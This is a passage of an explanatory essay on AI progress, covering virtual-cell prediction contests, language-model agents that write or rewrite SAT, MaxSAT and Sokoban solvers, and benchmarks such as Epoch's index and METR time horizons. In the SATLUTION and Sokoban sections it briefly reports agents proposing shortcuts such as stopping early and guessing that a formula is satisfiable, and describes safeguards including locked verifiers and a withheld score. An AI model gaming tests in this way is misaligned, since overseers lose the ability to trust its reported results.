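A more serious objection is that when measurements are noisy and most effects are small, predicting the average gives a low error but doesn't help a biologist choose between two genes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites benchmarks on which pretrained networks do better and describes the matter as undecided. Other measures also have faults. One measure in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest run by the Arc Institute, tested whether a prediction resembled the right perturbation more than it resembled the others. Entrants found that they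 could raise this score by exaggerating the predicted effects.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute concluded in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. The winning team combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. The company Turbine reports in *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) that its team, Mean Predictors, came third on a broader ranking of seven measures. Turbine describes its entry as a regression model.

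The 2026 contest was harder. Teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they received only untreated examples, though they could use any other data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The score averages six measures, on a scale where predicting the average response scores 0 and repeating the real experiment scores 1 (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, 2026).

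The median team scored 0.071 on the practice cells. Wang and colleagues scored 0.108 there just by averaging the measured responses of related cell types, which put them 596th of 1,458. AI agents did much of the work on their final entry, which appears in the last row of the table. The other results come from DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

| Team | Main method | Final score |
|---|---|---|
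| Illumina | statistical transfer from its own atlas of over 200 cell lines | 0.440 |
| FlowState | separate models for the direction and size of effects, using 222 public datasets | 0.335 |
| X-team (Xaira) | pretrained network, combined with measured responses and statistical correction | 0.326 |
| VenusCell (102nd) | transfer from public datasets with learned corrections | 0.220 |

FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, finished ahead of a network trained on more than 37 million cells. The top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells. Such measurements were publicly available for 298 of the 300 genes, so the difficult part was predicting how a new type of cell would differ.

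The leading models did this poorly. Arc found that the models' predictions for the same gene in different cell types had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the real responses. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation significantly changed a few dozen genes, but Illumina's winning model typically predicted about 500.

The newest result is better for large networks. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Google DeepMind introduced on 1 December 2026. On one measure, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar scope. CellGemma is designed as a language model, but its tokens include genes, so it is a specialised network. It also has the simple baseline built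 in, because it learns only how each response differs from the average, just as the first tree in boosting does. Its developers ran the comparison themselves and used a different measure from the contest's, so a score on Arc's final test cells would be a useful check.

### What a learner can practise on

In mathematics, a program can generate new problems and check any number of attempted solutions exactly. AlphaProof depended on this. General models probably benefited too, because developers can automatically reward them for correct answers during training. That would help explain why general models overtook the hybrids so quickly.

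Every weather forecast can also be checked against what happened, but new observations can't be gathered faster than the weather occurs. The years from 1979 to 2017 provide only about 57,000 states of the atmosphere at six-hour intervals, and the rarest events may not appear among them. Learned models get some help from physics because they train on reconstructions that combine observations with ECMWF's physics-based model. They therefore partly learn that model's behaviour, just as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from Stockfish.

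In biology, each answer requires a laboratory experiment, and the result is noisy. The double-activation experiment tested 124 of the roughly 186 million possible pairs of the 19,264 genes it measured. Data from unperturbed cells gave only a weak benefit, which suggests that more cells don't help much if they are the wrong kind. CellGemma's final training covered 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines, but its results don't separate the effect of this broader data from that of the model's design.

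Funders are now paying for more experiments. In October 2026 the research organisation Biohub, with US government agencies and technology companies, announced $1.8 billion for open biological data (*International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data*, 2026). If a lack of data is the main obstacle, networks trained on the new measurements should start to predict where cell types respond differently. If they still give nearly the same answer for every cell type, the more likely cause is the models' design or noise in the measurements.

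## When a model calls or writes the solver

In AlphaGeometry and NeuralGCM, people decided how the network and the exact calculation would fit together. Language models can now do much of that design work by translating a problem for an existing solver, improving a solver's code or writing a new solver. This can work far better than having a model solve the problem alone. In the planning test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks by itself. In November 2026, an engineer reported that Claude models working under his direction had written a Sokoban solver that contains no neural network and beats every published one on two standard collections of levels.

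### One oven, three arrangements

Suppose a bakery has one oven and three orders. The pie takes one hour, the cake two and the bread three. A customer will collect the cake in three hours, and it has to cool for an hour first. The baker wants the smallest sum of the three finishing times.

A language model can translate this for a solver. It writes p, c and b for the hours at which the pie, the cake and the bread go into the oven, and states the conditions:

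c + 2 + 1 ≤ 3

p + 1 ≤ c or c + 2 ≤ p

minimise (p + 1) + (c + 2) + (b + 3)

The first line gives the cake two hours to bake and one to cool. The second keeps the pie and the cake from sharing the oven, and the other two pairs need similar lines. The solver schedules the cake first, then the pie, then the bread. They finish at hours 2, 3 and 6, for a total of 11. The solver can also prove that no schedule does better.

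Alternatively, the model can improve the solver and leave the bakery's problem unchanged. For example, it might make the solver always try to place the order with the tightest deadline first. This hardly matters with three orders, which have only six possible sequences, but it can matter with 20, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

In the third arrangement, the model writes a new solver. A short program that tries all six sequences would be enough for this bakery, but for 20 orders the model would have to design a program that recognises bad sequences early.

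Each arrangement allows different errors. Suppose the translating model leaves out the cooling hour, so that the first condition becomes c + 2 ≤ 3. The solver now starts with the pie, and the orders finish at hours 1, 3 and 6. The total of 10 looks better than the correct answer, and the solver can prove that it is optimal, but the customer gets a cake that hasn't cooled. Checking the proof won't reveal the problem, because the proof is correct for the conditions the solver was given.

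A bad edit to a solver can affect everyone who uses it. For example, a new rule might discard the only workable sequence, so the solver would report that no schedule exists. A proof checker can catch this kind of error by checking the solver's result against the original conditions. A newly written solver can contain the same kind of error and also misread the baker's request. The misreading is harder to find if the model never writes the conditions down separately from the code.

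### How often translations go wrong

A translation can be well formed and solvable but still wrong, as the bakery example shows, so the share of translations a solver accepts overstates the share that are correct. A better test is to start with a formal problem, describe it in words, have the model translate the description back, and check whether the two formal versions are equivalent.

Errors compound in a long translation as they do in a long search. If errors are independent, a model that translates each condition correctly 98% of the time will translate a whole problem with 30 conditions correctly only about 55% of the time.

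The planning experiment with Qwen3.5-27B showed that a model can do worse with a wrong description than with none, although this may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger. Researchers are working on the problem, and the June 2026 ICAPS workshop programme included a benchmark for translating ordinary language into planning models and a method for evaluating and repairing such translations.

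Users can catch some errors by testing the formal conditions against examples. The baker could list a few schedules that would be fine and a few that wouldn't. The baker needs both kinds, because only an unacceptable schedule, such as pie, cake, bread, can reveal a missing condition, and only an acceptable one can reveal a condition that the model shouldn't have added.

The choice of translation also affects speed. In the ICFP 2025 programming contest, Sakana AI used a language model to evolve its team's translation of a maze problem for a SAT solver. The most useful change, a different representation of how the rooms connect, let the team solve mazes with 30 rooms in a realistic time, which had been impossible before.

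### Agents that rewrite a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language-model agents edit entire SAT solvers, which run to tens of thousands of lines. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. It ran for 70 cycles, each with the same steps:

1. A Claude model studied the code and earlier results and planned a change.
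2. A second Claude model made the change.
3. The system compiled the new solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas.
4. It ran the solver on a larger set of formulas with known answers, checking every assignment and every proof.
5. If the solver passed, 800 computer nodes tested it on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition in about an hour, and the results went back to the first model.

Seventy such tests would take about 56,000 node-hours, so this was a search through possible programs as well as a writing exercise.

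Eleven versions crashed on some problems, four failed the correctness checks and nine became much slower. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both rounds of checks gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. They also gave the agents written rules about solver design and forbidden shortcuts. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without those rules, seven versions failed and eight were significantly worse. Some of the agents' ideas amounted to stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable.

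Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition problems. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives the official scores of the two leading entrants.

| Solver | Solved in the official competition | Solved in Yu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION solver | not an entrant | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (first place) | 327 | 334 |
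| Kissat-public (second place) | 321 | 331 |

The two entrants solved more problems in the second test because the hardware was different, so figures are comparable only within a column. The best SATLUTION solver beat the official winner by 13 problems. That is only 4% more, but it is more than twice the six-problem gap between the official first and second places.

Language models helped design the first of the 2025 winners, AE-Kissat-MAB, although Yu and colleagues describe the winners as human-designed. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) report using three models to improve AE-Kissat-MAB. DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, GPT-4.5 proposed new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. Most of the changes were to one function of an existing solver. Kissat-public, by Armin Biere and others, is probably a better stand-in for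 the best hand-built solver of that year, and SATLUTION beat it by 16 problems.

### Were the solvers tuned to the test?

SATLUTION's lead on the 2024 problems is weak evidence, because a system that gets 70 rounds of feedback on the same 400 problems may learn their peculiarities. The 2025 results are better evidence, since the agents received no feedback from that year's problems. According to Codel and colleagues, 184 of the 400 problems in 2025 were new submissions, 116 were older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 came from an earlier anniversary track.

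Human developers also tune their solvers on old competition problems, so the objection applies to both sides. They also know some of the new problems in advance, because every main-track team has to supply 20. Under the SAT Competition's 2026 rules, at least ten of these should take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute, but the team's own solver should be able to solve them within an hour. The main track has at least 300 problems, so a team's own submissions can make up at most about 7% of the test.

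Competition entrants have to submit their solvers before seeing the results, but Yu and colleagues tested theirs afterwards and reported the best three. If they chose those three by their 2025 scores, some of the lead is due to luck.

Tuning a solver to a type of problem is also different from tuning it to particular problems. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) deliberately tuned to types of problem. Their system, AutoModSAT, has DeepSeek-V3 rewrite seven functions of a simplified SAT solver separately for each of 11 datasets. The rewritten solvers' average time scores, which include penalties for unsolved problems, were more than 30% better than those of Kissat and CaDiCaL, two leading solvers. Even when the researchers tuned the settings of Kissat and CaDiCaL for each dataset, AutoModSAT had the best time score on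 eight of the 11.

The rewritten solvers worked on new problems of the same type but had difficulty with other types. Such a solver might suit a chip company that solves similar formulas every day, but it wouldn't win a general competition. On one dataset, tuned Kissat did far better than AutoModSAT, mostly because the tuning had switched off two simplification steps. AutoModSAT's language model could change only the seven functions, which didn't control such steps.

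### The AI sub-tracks of 2026

When solvers must be submitted before the evaluation, researchers can't pick the winners after seeing the results. In 2026 the SAT Competition created separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers within its Main, Experimental, Parallel and Cloud tracks. These entries have the same time and memory limits as the others, and a wrong answer disqualifies them too. They can't win the regular prizes, but under the rules the best AI-generated solver and the best AI-tuned solver in each track each receive an award.

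A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the satisfiable-formula category of the parallel AI track, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). The article says that an AI-tuned solver had to beat the best non-AI solver to receive an award. That would make the win impressive, but the published track rules don't contain this condition, and the article also promotes the software the team used.

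If the condition did apply, the team's solver beat every ordinary entry on satisfiable formulas in that track. This is plausible because Mallob, the strongest parallel solver overall, came first on unsatisfiable formulas in 2025 but second on satisfiable ones.

Mallob won the parallel track overall in 2026, as well as the part for unsatisfiable formulas. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that nobody tuned its code with AI and that no autonomous AI wrote any of it. The AI entries weren't eligible for the overall prize, so winning it doesn't by itself show that Mallob beat them. But SAtRes, which develops Mallob, also says that it solved more problems than any other system. Each side is therefore reporting on its own solver. The two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that a hand-built solver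 was still the strongest overall, while an AI-tuned one may have led on satisfiable formulas.

### Starting without a solver

It is easier for a language model to improve a champion SAT solver than to write a competitive one from scratch. *AutoSAT*, a July 2026 journal article by Sun, Ye and colleagues about an earlier system, reports that language models could not do the latter. Their programs were too simple, which the article attributes mainly to limits on how much text a model could handle at once. Those limits have since eased.

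*CoreForge*, a more recent attempt, got further on a related problem called MaxSAT, which is to find the assignment that satisfies as many conditions as possible. If the bakery couldn't meet the deadlines for all ten orders, for example, a MaxSAT solver could find the schedule that misses the fewest. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes how OpenAI models wrote CoreForge from about 30 research papers without seeing the code of any existing MaxSAT solver. The work took four weeks, more than 70 long prompts and most of the weekly allowance of a $20 subscription. The researchers chose the papers, ran the tests and decided which changes to keep, but they didn't inspect the more than 25,000 lines of code in detail.

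They tested three versions of CoreForge on 417 problems and found no wrong answers, although earlier testing had exposed bugs that the models then fixed. The versions beat several established solvers but not the best ones. Even counting a problem as solved if any version solved it, CoreForge missed 25 problems that UWrMaxSat-SCIP-MaxPre solved, and solved nine that UWrMaxSat-SCIP-MaxPre missed. Against maxcdcl, another strong solver, the counts were 41 and 19. However, 35 of those 41 missed problems belong to two families, so a few specific improvements could close much of the gap.

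The models were good at turning ideas from papers into code but worse at the low-level engineering that makes a solver fast. Some features needed many attempts, and adding new ones became harder as the program grew.

### Writing only the heuristic

In planning, a language model can write just the heuristic, the distance estimate that guides an existing planner's search, rather than the whole solver. At the ICAPS workshop, Elliot Gestrin and Jendrik Seipp presented heuristics that a language model had evolved for planning problems in general, and another team presented model-written heuristics for planning people's medication.

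In the Spanner domain, for example, a better estimate could avoid treating one spanner as enough for all the nuts. A model could write a function that compares the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners the worker is carrying or can still pick up ahead. If there are three loose nuts, one spanner in hand and one ahead, the function marks the state as unsolvable, and the planner can discard it long before the worker reaches the gate.

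An error in a heuristic usually does less harm than an error in a translation. The planner applies only legal actions, so any plan it returns works, however bad the heuristic is. A heuristic that ranks states badly makes the search slower. If it wrongly marks a state as a dead end, the planner may miss the only plan, and if it overestimates the remaining cost, A* may return a suboptimal plan. Ruling out these last two failures requires a proof that the heuristic makes neither error.

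### The Sokoban solver

Wrongly declaring a position hopeless is a particular danger in Sokoban, because solvers get much of their speed from recognising positions that can no longer lead to a solution. For instance, a box in a corner can never move again. Healey (2026), in *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, tested each new rule for discarding positions on 2,632 known solutions. He rejected any rule that would have cut off one of them, which caught two faulty rules. A separate program, which the agents weren't allowed to edit, replayed every solution the solver found.

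The solver, Soksolv, began as a plain brute-force search. The agents tested one idea at a time and kept those that solved more levels or saved time. Healey barred them from using machine learning inside the solver, reading rival solvers' code, or writing in answers to particular levels. One idea that made the search smaller was to treat all the squares the worker can reach without pushing a box as a single position, since walking doesn't change the puzzle. In one of Healey's examples, 56 sequences of three pushes lead to only 12 distinct positions.

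The project took 14 days. Healey used one long Claude Opus 5.5 session and about 430 subagents. These would have cost around $3,500 at the usual price per token, but he paid for a $100 subscription instead. He also used 15,000 processor-hours for development and testing, which would add about $750 at the five cents an hour assumed earlier.

With ten minutes per level, Soksolv solved 10 more levels than the next-best solver, Festival, in a collection of 3,272, and 18 more in a collection of 10,043. Each lead is less than 0.4% of the collection, but the remaining levels are very hard, and Soksolv solved 24 that no program had solved before. It was also about three times as fast on levels that other solvers can solve.

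Healey developed Soksolv on the same two collections, so the tuning objection is stronger here than for SATLUTION. Banning built-in answers doesn't stop the agents from keeping rules that happen to suit those levels. Testing on new levels would show whether Soksolv's small lead holds up, but it wouldn't change the more basic result that agents built a top-class solver from almost nothing.

The $4,250 cost looks reasonable if there are many levels to solve. At an assumed 66 cents for a direct answer that uses Gemini's full reasoning allowance, the same money would pay for about 6,400 attempts. That is fewer than the 9,756 different levels in the two collections, and many of the attempts would fail.

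### New problems at AtCoder

The tuning objection doesn't apply to the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly programming contest in Japan, because the problems are new. Contestants in the algorithm division write programs that have to compute exact answers efficiently, while those in the heuristic division write programs to score as highly as possible on an open-ended task. Both divisions test the third arrangement, since contestants have to work out a method and turn it into code.

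In 2025 the programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic division of a world coding competition. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. In the seven-hour algorithm contest, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

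The Decoder (2026) describes the algorithm contest as an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored. Sponsorship doesn't make the problems easier, but time was the only resource the two sides had in common, and a person can't try thousands of programs in parallel. The result shows what OpenAI's system can achieve within the time limit, but it is weaker evidence of how efficiently the system does so.

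### Who gets the credit?

If a language model writes a winning solver, supporters of structured methods can point out that the solver runs without the model. Soksolv, for example, wins by search, deduction and exact rules, which these supporters say such problems need.

Existing structured solvers also supplied much of the code. All five of SATLUTION's starting solvers were competition entries, and Kissat-public solved 95% as many of the 2025 problems as the best evolved version did. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that Armin Biere received an award for open-source solvers whose code underlies many competition winners. Two of CoreForge's three versions call existing solvers (SCIP and CP-SAT). Healey's agents didn't read rival programs, but they may well have learned the main ideas of Sokoban solving from their training data.

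The first argument for crediting the general model is that people also build on inherited code and ideas. AE-Kissat-MAB, for example, took first place with changes mostly to one function of Kissat. If the agents deserve no credit because they built on Kissat, neither do many human winners. Inherited code also can't explain the AtCoder result, since some of the world's best programmers knew the standard algorithms and still couldn't solve two of the problems. Finally, general-purpose Claude models worked on both SAT solvers and Sokoban, without a network designed for either.

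These arguments are about different questions. The structured method deserves the credit for solving each problem, because without the search the model would be working alone. The general model deserves much of the credit for designing the solver when it starts from almost nothing, as in Sokoban, and less when it starts from a champion solver. Soksolv therefore supports the claim that hard combinatorial problems need search, but is evidence against the claim that people have to write that search.

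People still did important work in most of these projects. Healey set the rules and insisted on a verifier that the agents couldn't change. Yu and colleagues wrote the performance tests and the first set of rules. They also withheld the competition's ranking score from the agents until after cycle 33, to discourage them from optimising for the score instead of solving more problems. An agent that chose its own tests might improve much more slowly, or only appear to improve.

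Giving the same agents starting solvers of different quality would help separate the agents' contribution from the starting solver's. *AutoSAT* gives some indication of the likely result. Its language models edited EasySAT, a basic solver of a few hundred lines, separately for each of 19 datasets. The edited versions beat MiniSat on 12 datasets but Kissat on only four. Those models are now old, and repeating the experiment with current agents and SATLUTION's 70 cycles would show how much of a champion solver's code agents still need.

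## How far progress is smooth and independent of architecture

Language models working alone have caught up with classical planners but not with chess engines, so progress has been much faster in some fields than in others. Many forecasters nevertheless extend a single curve for AI as a whole. Some assume only that capability rises smoothly with time or computation. Others also assume that a network's architecture, or basic design, hardly matters.

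Whether progress is smooth and whether it depends on architecture are separate questions. Progress could stay smooth because researchers replace each architecture once it stops improving. It could also be uneven with a single architecture if funding for computation arrived in bursts.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI merges the results of dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

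s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three values together from whatever scores are available, so models don't all have to take the same tests. It sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

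WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Under the formula, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds, s / (1 − s), by e^α. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the highest capability score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A 14-point gain triples the odds on WeirdML and multiplies them by 19 on ARC-AGI. If a model scores 20% on both, one that is 14 points better should score 43% on WeirdML and 83% on ARC-AGI. The index can therefore rise smoothly even when scores on single benchmarks change abruptly, such as the tenfold rise in solved planning tasks from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

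A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories. These correlations are high enough to justify an average, but a model can still be ahead overall and behind in one field.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. For most tasks, it pays professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then gets six attempts at each task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the analysts fit a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

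P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from scores. If h is two hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

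How long a task takes people only loosely predicts how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

### How steady the curves are

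Both measures rose faster in 2026 than before. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, an average rise of about 19 points a year.

METR (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Growth has therefore risen from roughly threefold to tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation. The 3.6-month estimate, from November,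 shows no slowdown yet.

The two measures aren't independent evidence, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons as one of the index's inputs. The human times are also uncertain. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks, which could change the doubling time.

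Whether a curve looks smooth also depends on its vertical axis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart of time horizons therefore doesn't mean that models improved by equal steps.

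### Differences between fields

The average does not show how a model's scores differ between mathematics and software. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Lee computed separate index scores for the two fields in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores represents about five months of progress.

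Two companies' indexes rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a general index and five points behind Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's index places it four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and two ahead of Fable 5.1. The scales have different units, so the gaps can't be compared directly, but the rankings still differ on whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Fable 5.1 and whether it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast that extends either curve therefore depends on that index's choice of benchmarks.

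The speed-up has been clearest where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. It also cautions that WeirdML has only a year of earlier data, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

METR added tasks that require judgement to its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work across several domains, METR had found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons on all economically valuable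 tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI staff tried six leading models on their everyday work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the growth rates differ too. He converted index scores into time horizons at 80% reliability and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is expected given METR's warning about messy work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the curves predict. This would undermine the forecasts more than the gap does, but four months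 of data from one company is too little to establish a different trend.

### A faster trend or a single jump?

Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated partly through one large step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential data from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

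In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suggested that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The distinction matters for forecasts because a permanently faster rate keeps widening the lead over the old trend, while a jump widens it only once.

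### Scaling laws within one architecture

The best evidence that architecture hardly matters comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next, and found that it follows a power law:

L(X) = (X_c / X)^α

X can be the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used for training, and each has its own constants X_c and α. If α is 0.08, doubling X lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying X by ten lowers it by 17%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

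Changing a network's width or depth had very little effect over a wide range. But all these networks were transformers, so this shows only that shape matters little within one architecture. The law also describes average success at predicting text, which can improve smoothly while a particular skill, such as classifying table rows, improves suddenly or not at all.

The scaling laws led to a wrong recommendation about how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Kaplan and colleagues' rule that the model should grow as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.271, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Later work, known as Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The error came partly from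 fitting the curves to small models.

### Comparing different architectures

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using ten architectures. The table shows some of their results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The large versions use roughly ten times as much computation per pass as the small ones.

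| Architecture | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| Transformer with a more flexible output layer (MoS) | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| Performer, which uses a cheaper form of attention | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| ALBERT, which reuses parameters across layers | 73.7 | 62.9 |

Tay and colleagues found that the plain transformer scaled best overall, although it wasn't the best at every size. MoS beat it at the small size but not at the large one, and ALBERT got worse as it grew. Forecasts of the best available system can still hold if developers abandon designs that scale badly, but progress then depends on somebody finding a design that scales.

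Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation a better design saves. They define the gain f(C) so that the new method matches the old one's result at budget C while using only C / f(C). Suppose the old method's reducible loss, the part that more training can remove, is a·C^(−α), and the new one's is b·C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives

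f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is the same at every budget if the exponents are equal, and grows with the budget if β is larger. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, f grows as C^0.2, so a budget ten thousand times larger makes the gain 6.3 times larger.

They found that an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, undoing four improvements made to transformers since 2017 hardly changed the scaling exponent, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' result.

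Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction. These two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets were about a million times larger than the ones where their fits began. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could shrink the transformer's advantage.

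An earlier estimate of the transformer's contribution was much lower. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed published models and put the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, or a fifth of the algorithmic progress over nine years. They also saw no clear slowdown after its release, though one might expect a slowdown if it had supplied most of the progress. The size of its contribution is therefore still uncertain.

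Newer architectures have brought smaller gains. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer training tokens, making it about 1.5 times as token-efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the computation used to train notable models, so the new design was equivalent to about four months of that growth. The hybrid's coding score was lower than the transformer's until a later stage of training.

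It is unclear whether such gains grow with scale. *Complex KDA* (2026) fitted scaling laws to transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids, and found no clear pattern in the exponents that would explain why the models' relative advantages changed. But one exponent for a standard transformer had an interval from 0.33 to 0.46, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that matters at much larger scales.

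### What each forecast assumes

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. It then projects when somebody could afford that much. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model adds a feedback loop, in which AI automates more and more research, speeding up its own development.

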